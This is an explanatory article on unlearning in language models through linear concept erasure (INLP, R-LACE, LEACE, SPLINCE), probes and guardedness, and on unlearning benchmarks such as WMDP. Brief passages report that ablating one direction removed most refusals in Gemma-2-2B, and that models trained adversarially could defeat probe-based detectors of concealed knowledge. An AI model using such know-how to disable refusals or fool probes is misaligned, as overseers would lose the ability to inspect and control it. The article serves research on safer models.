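# Erasing knowledge from language models by making it undecodable: linear erasure and training against probes

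## What it means for knowledge to be undecodable

Machine unlearning means altering a trained AI model so that it loses a specific part of what it learned, such as a private person's details or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The clean way to do this is to delete the documents containing that information and train again from scratch. Retraining a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) for every request costs too much, so researchers edit the finished model instead. They usually use two datasets, a forget set of content the model should lose and a retain set that represents everything it should still do as well as before.

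Early unlearning methods penalised the model's answers. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, contrasts these with representation-level methods, which target the knowledge itself by altering the internal vectors a model computes while producing an answer. An ambitious version of representation-level unlearning aims to make the knowledge undecodable, meaning that nobody who inspects those vectors after the edit should be able to work out the removed content from them.

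### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, called a hidden state or activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in. This running sum is called the residual stream. In Meta's 2023 Llama-2 models, each vector has 4,096 to 8,192 coordinates, depending on the model.

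A model may know that the Lisbon earthquake happened in 1755 in the limited sense that it correctly finishes the sentence "The Lisbon earthquake struck in the year". The prompt does not contain the year, so it must come from the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), and the hidden states come to carry it somewhere between the first layer and the last. To find out where, an auditor can collect several thousand other events with known dates, run each name through the model, and save the hidden state h at the name's last token in some middle layer. The auditor then fits a formula, year ≈ w·h + b, where w has one entry per coordinate of h and b is a constant. A small predictor of this kind, trained on frozen hidden states, is called a probe. Finally, the auditor applies the probe to the hidden state for the Lisbon earthquake, which was not used in the fitting. If the result is near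 1755, the hidden state carries the date in a readable form.

It matters that the auditor kept Lisbon out of the fitting, because a probe fitted on that event alone could store 1755 in b and output it for any vector, including one from a model with no information about the event.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran this kind of audit on Llama-2. Their data included the death years of 37,539 historical figures and the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books. A linear probe on a layer 60% of the way up the largest model explained about 84% of the variation in death years and 89% in release dates, on examples it had not seen. A small neural network used as the probe did no better. The probes' predictions improved steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and asking the model for the date in the prompt made almost no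 difference.

A date may be readable from a model's hidden state even if the model doesn't use it, as Gurnee and Tegmark caution. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the hidden state and observing the output. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) did this with OLMo2-7B, an open model, on prompts of the form "In [year], there". It found a linear subspace of the residual stream, a handful of directions among thousands, that determines which verb tense the model picks. Replacing the contents of this subspace with those from a prompt about another year changes the tense to match that year.

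### Guardedness, and why the class of predictors matters

When a probe fails, it shows only that this particular probe failed to read the label. Anyone claiming that no predictor can read the label has to specify which predictors the claim covers. The standard notion, guardedness, is always defined relative to a class of predictors.

Let X be the hidden state, Z the label, and V a class of predictors that includes all constant guesses. Suppose Z is whether an event happened before 1800, and 60% of the auditor's events did. A predictor that ignores X and always answers "60% likely" has an average log loss (the usual penalty for misplaced confidence) of about 0.67. X guards Z against V if the best member of V, with full access to X, cannot get below the loss of the best constant guess:

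min over η in V of E[loss(η(X), Z)] = min over constants c of E[loss(c, Z)]

The baseline here is 60% accuracy rather than 50%, so a probe with 60% accuracy has recovered nothing about Z. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the best-known linear eraser, requires the equality to hold for every convex loss and calls the result linear guardedness when V is the class of linear predictors. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) allows a tolerance, so the best member of V may reduce uncertainty about Z by less than some small ε.

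A two-dimensional example shows how much depends on V. Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state carry the date, with events after 1800 in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants and earlier events in the other two. If the clusters are placed symmetrically, both groups have the same average position, and no linear predictor beats the constant guess (equal averages are exactly the condition for linear guardedness, as the next section shows). But the product of the two coordinates is positive for every later event and negative for every earlier one, so a predictor that uses the product can recover the label perfectly. A kernel predictor is a linear predictor on an enlarged list of features computed from the original coordinates, which can include such products. The choice of kernel fixes this list, whereas a neural network learns its own features during training.

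Real representations behave like the toy case. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) started with word vectors from which every predictor tested could tell male-associated from female-associated words more than 99% of the time. After gender was erased with a linear kernel, a linear predictor scored 54%, but a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97%. The network still scored 97% every time gender was erased with a richer kernel. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial predictor with the same settings scored 59% on average, but one with different settings scored 98%. The sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear one, so a nonlinear class is not always stronger than a linear one.

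A linear readout can also recover a label indirectly. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell point out that a softmax classifier, which picks the highest-scoring of several options, can identify the quadrant a point falls in, and the quadrant determines the label. The last step of a language model is a choice of this kind over its whole vocabulary.

Guardedness depends on the data as well as the class of probes. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a fitted linear eraser guarantees linear guardedness on the data used to fit it, but not necessarily on new data. A linear probe trained on that same data is therefore guaranteed to perform at chance, so the result is not evidence of erasure. They also show that a label can be linearly unreadable over a whole population but readable within its subgroups. In the running example, the century of an event might be unreadable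 across events in general but readable among battles.

Guardedness against every possible predictor amounts to statistical independence between the hidden state and the label, which nobody can verify by trying probes one at a time. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) designed a method that aims for this and tracked how much useful information the representation lost as it erased more of the concept. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), such nonlinear methods have advanced in practice but offer limited guarantees of complete erasure.

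### From protected attributes to facts

These tools come from research on fairness. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, wanted representations of people from which a classifier could predict, for example, income but not gender. They trained two networks against each other. An adversary learned to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation, and an encoder learned to produce representations on which the adversary did badly. An encoder with no other duty would win by mapping everyone to the same vector, so their full objective also rewarded it for keeping enough information to reconstruct the input and to support the intended prediction. They found the balance delicate, because an adversary that is too good or too poor gives the encoder little to learn from. Training of this two-sided kind is called minimax training. (They trace the idea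 back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.)

A second line of work applied simpler tools to text. Starting in 2016 with the removal of gender from word vectors, researchers looked for the directions in a representation that a linear classifier uses to predict gender or race, and projected them out. This is called concept erasure, and the function that removes the concept is called an eraser.

Erasing a date, or a field like virology, differs from erasing gender in several ways. Gender is one label with a few values, and it applies to every example in the dataset. The forget set of an unlearning task may hold thousands of separate facts, each with its own answer, so there may be no single Z to erase. The source of the information also differs. The text of a short biography reveals the person's gender, and the eraser stops that information from passing through. The weights, not the prompt,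 supply the year 1755, so an eraser that removes it at one layer leaves the source in place.

For facts, it is also too strong to require that no predictor can decode the knowledge. As long as the hidden state identifies the Lisbon earthquake, a predictor that contains a table of earthquakes can output 1755. The only way to defeat that predictor is to make the model unable to recognise the event, which usually removes more than anyone wants. A better test is whether a predictor that doesn't already contain the date can get it from the hidden state, so it is important to test predictors on facts held out from their training. A large pretrained decoder is hard to use for this test because it may already contain the date.

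Removing hazardous knowledge can also damage harmless knowledge of closely related subjects. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a method which left a model's knowledge of general biology and computer science mostly intact greatly reduced its scores on introductory virology and computer security.

### Benchmarks and a common baseline

Li and colleagues' benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), consists of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover topics closely related to dangerous knowledge but don't contain that knowledge themselves. Guessing at random gives an average score of 25%. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while the version that *ICCU* (2026) used has 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

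*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs, which lets them control exactly where it learned the facts, and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores a method on six criteria, including whether the model still reproduces the text and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in its training data.

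Later work most often compares its methods with RMU on WMDP, and *Position* (2024) describes RMU as the main baseline from the WMDP paper. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RMU trains the model to move its hidden states on harmful text towards a fixed random direction. A retain term keeps the hidden states on ordinary text near their original values. One version of the WMDP paper presents a similar method called CUT, which pushes the hidden states along the difference between two prompts, one presenting the model as a novice in the hazardous field and the other as an expert.

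### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who report that a model has "forgotten" something may mean any of three things.

The output claim is that the model does not produce the answer. For example, when asked about Lisbon, it refuses or gives the wrong year. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) points out that TOFU, MUSE and WMDP all score unlearning mainly this way.

Calling knowledge undecodable means claiming that an auditor cannot use a probe to read the answer from the model's hidden states. The claim is incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the class of probes and the data.

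The weights claim is that the model no longer contains the answer in any form. One strict standard is that the model should match the one developers would have got by training from scratch without the forget set. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, call this true forgetting and conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves it. A more practical test is relearning, in which researchers fine-tune the model briefly and measure how fast the knowledge returns.

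If the weights claim holds, the other two follow for any prompt that does not give the answer away. Little follows in the other direction. A model can fail every question about the Lisbon earthquake while its middle layers still encode 1755. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports this pattern for various unlearning methods. Conversely, Gurnee and Tegmark's results imply that a probe on one of the first layers of an untouched model would read dates poorly, even though the model answers correctly a few dozen layers later. If a developer makes the date unreadable by installing an eraser at layer 20, anyone with a copy of the model can remove it.

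The CUT experiments of Li and colleagues provide evidence for two of the claims. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, close to guessing, while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. This supports the output claim. They then trained linear probes on half of the questions to pick the correct option from the hidden states, tested them on the other half, and found accuracy only slightly above chance at every layer. This supports a probe claim for linear probes choosing among four letters. They concluded that the method does more than hide the information superficially. That may be true, but a linear four-way probe is weak evidence for it, because the word-vector experiments showed that linear probes can miss a lot.

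Probes can still distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge in some cases. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) found that when a model concealed an answer it knew, the answer could still be decoded from its internals. When unlearning had removed the answer, the signal fell to the level of items the model had never known. The test worked on models that had not been trained to evade it. A model trained adversarially to hide what it recognizes could defeat the test, and training a model against probes applies similar pressure.

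## Linear erasure step by step: INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

A linear eraser takes a hidden state x and outputs Px + b, where P is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. It aims to achieve linear guardedness for a label Z while changing x as little as possible. The best-known methods for choosing P and b are INLP (iterative nullspace projection), R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) sorts them by how they find the concept. INLP and R-LACE train predictors of the label and choose P to make them fail, while LEACE computes its eraser from covariances. All three need hidden states with known labels.

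A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is 0.8, so they are strongly correlated. Half of the examples have label 1 and half have label 0. Examples with label 1 average 0.4 on x₁, those with label 0 average −0.4, and both groups average 0 on x₂. The label therefore has covariance 0.2 with x₁ and 0 with x₂.

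The best linear probe for the label uses both coordinates, even though only x₁ appears to matter. Much of the variation in x₁ is unrelated to the label, and x₂ tracks that unrelated part. A least-squares probe therefore computes x₁ − 0.8x₂ and explains 44% of the variance in the label, against 16% for a probe that sees x₁ alone. This means the direction a probe reads is different from the direction in which the two groups differ. Most of the differences between INLP, R-LACE and LEACE follow from this distinction.

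### INLP: a loop of probes and projections

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP. It runs as a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight vector w, to predict the label from the hidden states.
2. Remove from every hidden state its component along w, replacing x with x − (w·x)w/(w·w). The classifier now gives every example the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected hidden states.
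4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

The vectors that a classifier scores as zero form its nullspace, hence the method's name. The final P projects onto the intersection of all the classifiers' nullspaces. When training starts from zero weights, each new w is a weighted sum of hidden states that no longer contain the earlier directions, so it is perpendicular to all of them. With a two-valued label, each round therefore removes exactly one dimension.

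Each round makes the smallest change that disables the current classifier, because an orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point in the nullspace. But repeated rounds can remove far more than erasing the label requires. In the two-coordinate example, a least-squares version of INLP first removes the direction (1, −0.8). The remaining dimension, along (0.8, 1), still covaries with the label, so a new probe explains about 3.5% of the label's variance. A second round removes that dimension too, which reduces the hidden state to zero, although setting x₁ to 0 and leaving x₂ unchanged would have been enough to erase the label.

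Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-associated, 7,500 female-associated and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, though a small neural network still scored 85.0%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions to remove, brought linear accuracy down to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%.

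INLP reduced accuracy more on hidden states from BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The task was to predict which of 28 professions a short biography described, without using the person's gender. INLP needed 300 classifiers, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The loss also depends on how closely the erased label is tied to the task. In a test on tweets, INLP erased the writer's dialect from a sentiment classifier. Sentiment accuracy fell by one point when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, and by 17 points (from 84% to 67%) when 80% of the positive tweets came from speakers of one dialect.

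*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that the loop is often unnecessary. Its Mean Projection method removes a single direction, the difference between the two class means. On the word vectors, it gave as much linear protection as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations, but according to the paper, the extra rounds probably don't remove subtler forms of bias. In the two-coordinate example, Mean Projection sets x₁ to 0.

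### R-LACE: a game against every linear predictor

INLP responds to one classifier at a time. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead looked for a projection that works against all linear predictors at once. They set the problem up as a game:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Here yₙ is the label of example n and θ is the predictor's weight vector. The predictor chooses θ to minimize the loss, and the eraser chooses P to maximize it. P must be an orthogonal projection that removes at most k dimensions, where the user sets k. Without that limit, the eraser could maximize the loss by removing every dimension.

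For linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction of the covariance between the hidden states and the label. In the example this direction is (1, 0), so the solution again sets x₁ to 0. INLP would instead start by removing the best regressor's direction, (1, −0.8). Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues use this mismatch to prove that INLP does not always find the smallest set of directions to remove.

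The R-LACE paper gives no exact solution for classification. The optimisation is hard because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that is easier to optimise over, the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total. It alternates a gradient step on θ, which lowers the loss, with a gradient step on P, which raises it. After each step on P, it moves P back to the nearest matrix in this set by shifting and clipping the eigenvalues. When the search ends, it rounds the result to a true projection.

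These alternating updates are not guaranteed to converge, and in their experiments the loss did not converge smoothly, so they tested P during training. On the word vectors, they ran 50,000 iterations, and after every 1,000 batches they froze P, trained a predictor to convergence and recorded its loss. They kept the P with the highest loss.

The method removed far fewer dimensions than INLP. On the word vectors, removing one dimension reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50%, a level INLP had not reached after removing 20. The table shows the results for the biographies, using BERT hidden states compressed to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

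| Eraser | Dimensions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

A single round of INLP has almost no effect here, and a hundred rounds lower accuracy on professions by seven points. R-LACE erases gender by removing one dimension, which lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. On the word vectors, though, nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender more than 90% of the time.

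### LEACE: when linear guardedness holds

Both of the earlier methods search for an eraser and then check whether it worked. *LEACE* starts from an exact description of what it means to have worked. It proves that the following statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor beats the best constant guess, for any convex loss (linear guardedness).
- Every class has the same mean hidden state.
- Every coordinate of the hidden state has zero covariance with the label.

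Suppose every class has the same mean. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average prediction for that class (Jensen's inequality). Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction over a class is its prediction at the class mean. The class means are equal, so this average prediction is the same for every class. Always guessing it would therefore do at least as well as using the predictor.

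In the other direction, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under log loss. Then, starting from that guess, a small change to the weights cannot reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss must be zero. For class j, the slope with respect to the weights works out as

P(Z = j) · (E[x] − E[x | Z = j])

This is zero only if the mean of class j equals the overall mean. The statement about covariance follows from one line of algebra. If Zⱼ is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else, then

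Cov(xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[xᵢ | Z = j] − E[xᵢ])

which is zero exactly when the means agree. Nothing in the argument requires the hidden states to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The covariance condition also works for numerical labels, such as the year of an event, as long as the probe is a least-squares regression.

Let Σxz be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of x and the label Z. Since Cov(Px + b, Z) = PΣxz, the result implies that a linear eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣxz = 0. That is, P must send to zero every direction in which the class means differ. Mean Projection and spectral attribute removal (SAL) both work because they meet this condition. SAL removes these directions by orthogonal projection for labels with any number of values.

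### The smallest edit

The condition PΣxz = 0 determines which directions P must destroy, but not where P sends the others. LEACE chooses P and b to minimize the expected squared change, E‖Px + b − x‖², subject to this condition.

In the two-coordinate example, any linear eraser replaces x₁ with a combination ax₁ + cx₂, whose covariance with the label is 0.2a. This covariance must be zero, so a = 0 and the new first coordinate is a multiple of x₂. The multiple closest to x₁ on average is 0.8x₂, the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂. The second coordinate already has no covariance with the label, so it can stay unchanged. LEACE therefore maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂).

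Both new coordinates are multiples of x₂, whose covariance with the label is 0, so no linear probe can read the label. The expected squared change is

E[(x₁ − 0.8x₂)²] = 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.64 = 0.36

Setting x₁ to 0, as Mean Projection and the regression version of R-LACE do, also erases the label completely, but the mean squared change is E[x₁²] = 1. LEACE makes a smaller change because it keeps the part of x₁ that can be predicted from x₂, which is uncorrelated with the label.

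With thousands of coordinates, the same calculation has a general formula. Let μ be the mean hidden state and Σxx the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Then

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

W is the inverse square root of Σxx (a pseudoinverse if some directions never vary), and W⁺ undoes it. Multiplying by W is called whitening, because it transforms the data so that all directions have variance 1 and no two are correlated. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WΣxz, which are the directions that covary with the label after whitening. LEACE subtracts the mean, whitens, picks out the part that covaries with the label, unwhitens that part and subtracts it from x.

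In the example, whitening maps (x₁, x₂) to 0.745 · (2x₁ − x₂, 2x₂ − x₁). In these coordinates, the covariance with the label points along (2, −1). Projecting onto that direction and unwhitening gives (x₁ − 0.8x₂, 0). Subtracting this from (x₁, x₂) leaves (0.8x₂, x₂), as before.

The general proof that this is the smallest edit follows the hand calculation. Each coordinate of the output can be treated separately, since the squared change is a sum over coordinates. Any coordinate of x is a weighted sum of whitened coordinates, which can be rotated so that the first few carry all the covariance with the label and the rest carry none. The constraint requires the eraser to put zero weight on those first few. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the expected squared change is the sum of the squared differences between the old and new weights, so it is smallest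 when all the other weights stay the same. Since this holds for each output coordinate separately, the same P is best no matter how the squared distance weights the coordinates.

LEACE is an oblique projection. It moves each point onto a subspace along the direction being removed, which need not be perpendicular to that subspace. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in its subspace, but a different subspace may lie closer to the data. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the common practice of steering a model away from a concept by projecting out the difference of class means is equivalent to LEACE only if the hidden states have mean zero and are already white.

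An oblique projection can make vectors longer. In the example, (0, 1) becomes (0.8, 1). When *LEACE* applied the method at every layer in turn, the hidden states at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. The paper fixed this by mixing P with the corresponding orthogonal projection. Any such mixture maps Σxz to zero, so the guarantee still holds.

### Rank, cost and damage

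LEACE removes as many dimensions as Σxz has independent columns. For a label with k values this is at most k − 1, because the k indicators always add up to 1. *LEACE* tested this on BERT with an 18-value part-of-speech label, and the method removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 18 per round, and a classifier still beat guessing after 20 rounds, when 360 dimensions were gone.

This difference changed the conclusion of an experiment to find where BERT relies on parts of speech. The method was to erase them at one layer and measure how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. INLP deletes hundreds of dimensions, which damages the model for reasons unrelated to parts of speech, so its result is weak evidence of where BERT uses them.

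LEACE also takes little compute. It needs only the mean and two covariance matrices, which a program can update batch by batch without storing the hidden states, and then one matrix decomposition. In the biography experiments it ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE and needed no gradient-based training. Gaintseva and colleagues note that an edit of this form can be folded into the model's weights when it acts on the output of a component such as an attention layer. The edit then adds no computation when the model runs.

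The evidence that LEACE does less damage than R-LACE is weaker. On the biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% after refitting the profession classifier. R-LACE reduced it by only 0.3 points in its own paper, but that paper used compressed hidden states and a different test procedure. *LEACE* reports that R-LACE came close to perfect erasure with a similarly small edit. LEACE's clear advantages over R-LACE are its speed and its guarantee.

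The comparison with SAL is cleaner, because SAL removes the same directions as LEACE and differs only in how it maps the rest. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, ran both on the full set of biographies with the profession classifier frozen. Accuracy was 81.3% before erasure, 81.1% after LEACE and 78.4% after SAL. After they retrained the classifier, both methods scored about 81.5%.

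They also proved why this should happen. If two erasers destroy the same directions, an invertible linear map turns one's output into the other's. A linear classifier trained from scratch, with no penalty on large weights, can absorb that map, so it makes identical predictions in both cases. The size of the edit therefore matters when the rest of the system stays fixed. This is usually the case in a language model, because the later layers were trained on the original hidden states and nobody retrains them after installing the eraser.

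### Erasing with the label in hand

LEACE needs labels only for fitting. Afterwards it applies the same function to every hidden state, whatever its label. If the label of each example is known at run time, a still smaller edit is possible. *LEACE* calls this version oracle LEACE:

x′ = x − ΣxzΣzz⁺(Z − E[Z])

Here Σzz is the covariance matrix of the label. The formula uses ordinary regression to predict the hidden state from the label, then subtracts the prediction and adds back the overall mean. For a categorical label, this shifts all hidden states in a class by the same vector, so that all the class means coincide.

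In the two-coordinate example, oracle LEACE subtracts 0.4 from x₁ when the label is 1, adds 0.4 when the label is 0, and leaves x₂ unchanged. The expected squared change is 0.16, less than half the change under ordinary LEACE.

This suits offline analysis, where a researcher has a labelled dataset and wants to see how a model behaves without a certain feature. It is a poor fit for unlearning. An eraser that hid the date of the Lisbon earthquake this way would need the date (or at least its century) as input each time someone asked, so the system would still contain the fact.

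### Keeping what a task needs

LEACE penalizes all changes to a representation equally, even along directions that matter for something the model should still do. If the erased label is correlated with a useful one, the edit can also remove much of the useful signal.

Holstege and colleagues addressed this with SPLINCE, which one version of their paper spells SPLICE. They take a second label Y, for the task worth protecting, and add a condition to the one LEACE already has:

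PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy

SPLINCE requires an eraser that removes all covariance with the concept and leaves covariance with the task unchanged. Among the matrices that do both, it picks the one with the smallest expected squared change to the representations. This eraser also has a closed form, which consists of whitening, an oblique projection and unwhitening. A solution exists as long as the concept and the task share no direction after whitening.

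Suppose that in the running example a task label has covariance 0.3 with each coordinate. LEACE outputs (0.8x₂, x₂), which lowers the first coordinate's covariance with the task to 0.24. SPLINCE outputs (x₂, x₂), which restores it to 0.3 and raises the expected squared change only from 0.36 to 0.40. If the task instead has covariance 0.3 with x₁ and only 0.1 with x₂, SPLINCE must output (3x₂, x₂), and the change is 5.2, compared with 0.36 for LEACE. If the task had no covariance with x₂, no solution would exist, because the task and the concept would covary with the representation along the same direction.

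SPLINCE has a real advantage when the erased and protected labels are strongly correlated. In one experiment, Holstege and colleagues erased gender from biographies while protecting the label "professor", on data where the two labels agreed 90% of the time. LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the hidden states' covariance with the professor label, and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by construction.

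They also tested frozen language models on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", which the model had to continue with "he" or "she". Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The goal was to remove the influence of the stereotype and keep that of the fact. In Llama-2 7B, one extra point of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE, where 1 means no influence. The factor for the factual score was 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore kept the factual signal but also amplified it, so preserving the covariance did not leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

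The method's accuracy dropped as Holstege and colleagues applied it to more layers of the same model, in a test of pronoun resolution with 40 professions as the protected label. They suspect that protecting 40 labels at once leaves too little freedom to keep the edit small.

### Which method suits which setting

LEACE is the natural default for a frozen language model when the label is known only during fitting. It guarantees linear guardedness on the fitting data with the smallest edit that achieves it. Mean Projection and SAL are simpler and do about as well if a linear classifier will be retrained on the erased hidden states. SPLINCE is worth the extra distortion when the user knows which task the erasure might harm, that task is strongly correlated with the concept, and the edit is confined to one late layer.

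R-LACE is useful mainly when the user wants an orthogonal projection of a fixed rank. For a label with hundreds of values, LEACE may remove hundreds of dimensions. R-LACE can instead search for the best ten to remove, but the erasure is then incomplete and the computation takes much longer.

Of the three methods, INLP removes the most and has the weakest guarantee, but its loop is easy to adapt. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues trained each round's classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession, which made gender harder to decode within each profession too. Plain LEACE, fitted once on all the data, does not guarantee that gender is undecodable within each profession.

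Some nonlinear erasers use LEACE as a first stage. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) runs an orthogonal version of LEACE before its own projection, because the nonlinear objective alone does not force the class means to match.

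## Applying a linear eraser to facts and hazardous subjects

A linear eraser needs a label for every example, but the only label that comes with a set of virology papers is that someone wants the model to forget them. To use an eraser on knowledge, a developer has to choose a label, collect hidden states to fit the eraser, and decide where in the model to apply it.

### Choosing the label

The obvious way to erase a hazardous subject is to label text about hazardous biology 1 and all other text 0. With two classes, LEACE removes one of the 4,096 dimensions of the hidden states in the smallest Llama-2 model. On the fitting data, no linear probe at the layer where LEACE was applied can then distinguish hazardous biology from other text.

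Using LEACE to erase whether a text is about a virus need not remove anything the model knows about viruses. The hidden states of passages about three different viruses all encode that the text is about a virus, but they also differ in ways that identify each virus and its properties. LEACE moves every hidden state along the same line, so these differences survive in all other directions. It also doesn't change the weights of later layers, which supply further facts about each virus.

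Erasing the subject could still work if later layers used it as an on/off switch. Refusal, a model's trained habit of declining harmful requests, seems to work this way. In the master's thesis *Deleting Biological Weapons Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Castaing (2025) removed a single direction from Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, which eliminated more than 90% of its refusals.

The same approach failed to remove knowledge. Castaing trained a linear probe to separate WMDP biology questions from harmless prompts written by another language model. At layer 16 the probe reached 100% accuracy on test prompts. Castaing then disabled refusals, so that they would not be mistaken for ignorance, and projected the probe's direction out of the hidden states. The model's answers barely changed. Steering, which adds a large multiple of the direction instead, brought the WMDP biology score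 close to guessing, but partly because the model became incoherent on other subjects too. Castaing suggests that refusal is a simple concept, while knowledge of biological weapons combines many.

The thesis is weak evidence about linear erasure in general. Projecting out one probe's direction amounts to a single round of INLP, which left gender 99% readable in the biography experiments, so the subject label may have survived the edit. Castaing also suspects that the probe's perfect score reflects overfitting or some other difference between the two sets of prompts.

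A second possible label is the correct option of a multiple-choice question. This label has four values, so LEACE removes three directions, and the natural place to fit the eraser is the last token of the question, just before the model prints a letter. This erases very little knowledge. Shuffling the options changes the label but not the fact, and the model may still be able to write out the answer in its own words. The directions that encode "the answer is C" are probably also similar for history and virology questions, so the eraser could lower scores on harmless quizzes. The eraser might push a WMDP score to 25%, which is chance level, without making the model forget anything.

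The last option is to erase the content of a fact, such as the year of the Lisbon earthquake. The label has to be the year of each event in a large collection, because 1755 is the same for every example about Lisbon and a constant has no covariance with anything. If the year is treated as a number, the eraser removes one direction and blocks only least-squares probes. It also targets the dates of all the events, although the developer may have wanted to remove just one.

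When the label is treated as a category, LEACE removes up to k − 1 directions for k classes. A question with 5,000 possible answers can therefore require removing 4,999 directions, more than the hidden state of the smallest Llama-2 model has. The eraser would then have to destroy the whole hidden state. A shortage of data causes problems with even fewer classes. If each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions had a different answer, each class would contain a single example, and giving all classes the same mean would require giving all 1,273 questions the same hidden state.

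| Label | Classes | Directions LEACE removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (hazardous biology or not) | 2 | 1 | Differences between texts within the subject |
| Correct option of a question | 4 | Up to 3 | The fact itself, apart from its letter |
| Year of an event, as a number | Not applicable | 1 | Anything a least-squares probe can't read |
| Answer, one class per possible answer | Thousands | Up to thousands | Possibly nothing |

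No published study appears to have tested LEACE or INLP on WMDP or on factual recall. In its experiment on text-generating models, *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also used grammatical labels, on BERT. INLP, Mean Projection and LEACE all reduced probes to about the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, but INLP changed the model much more than the other two. These results show that linear erasure works on labels that apply to every word in a text. Whether it can make a model forget a subject remains largely untested, and Castaing's thesis comes closest to testing it.

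### Correlated features in the fitting data

An eraser removes whatever separates the two classes in the fitting data, which may include more than the developer intended. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may likewise use other features that correlate with the label, even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly.

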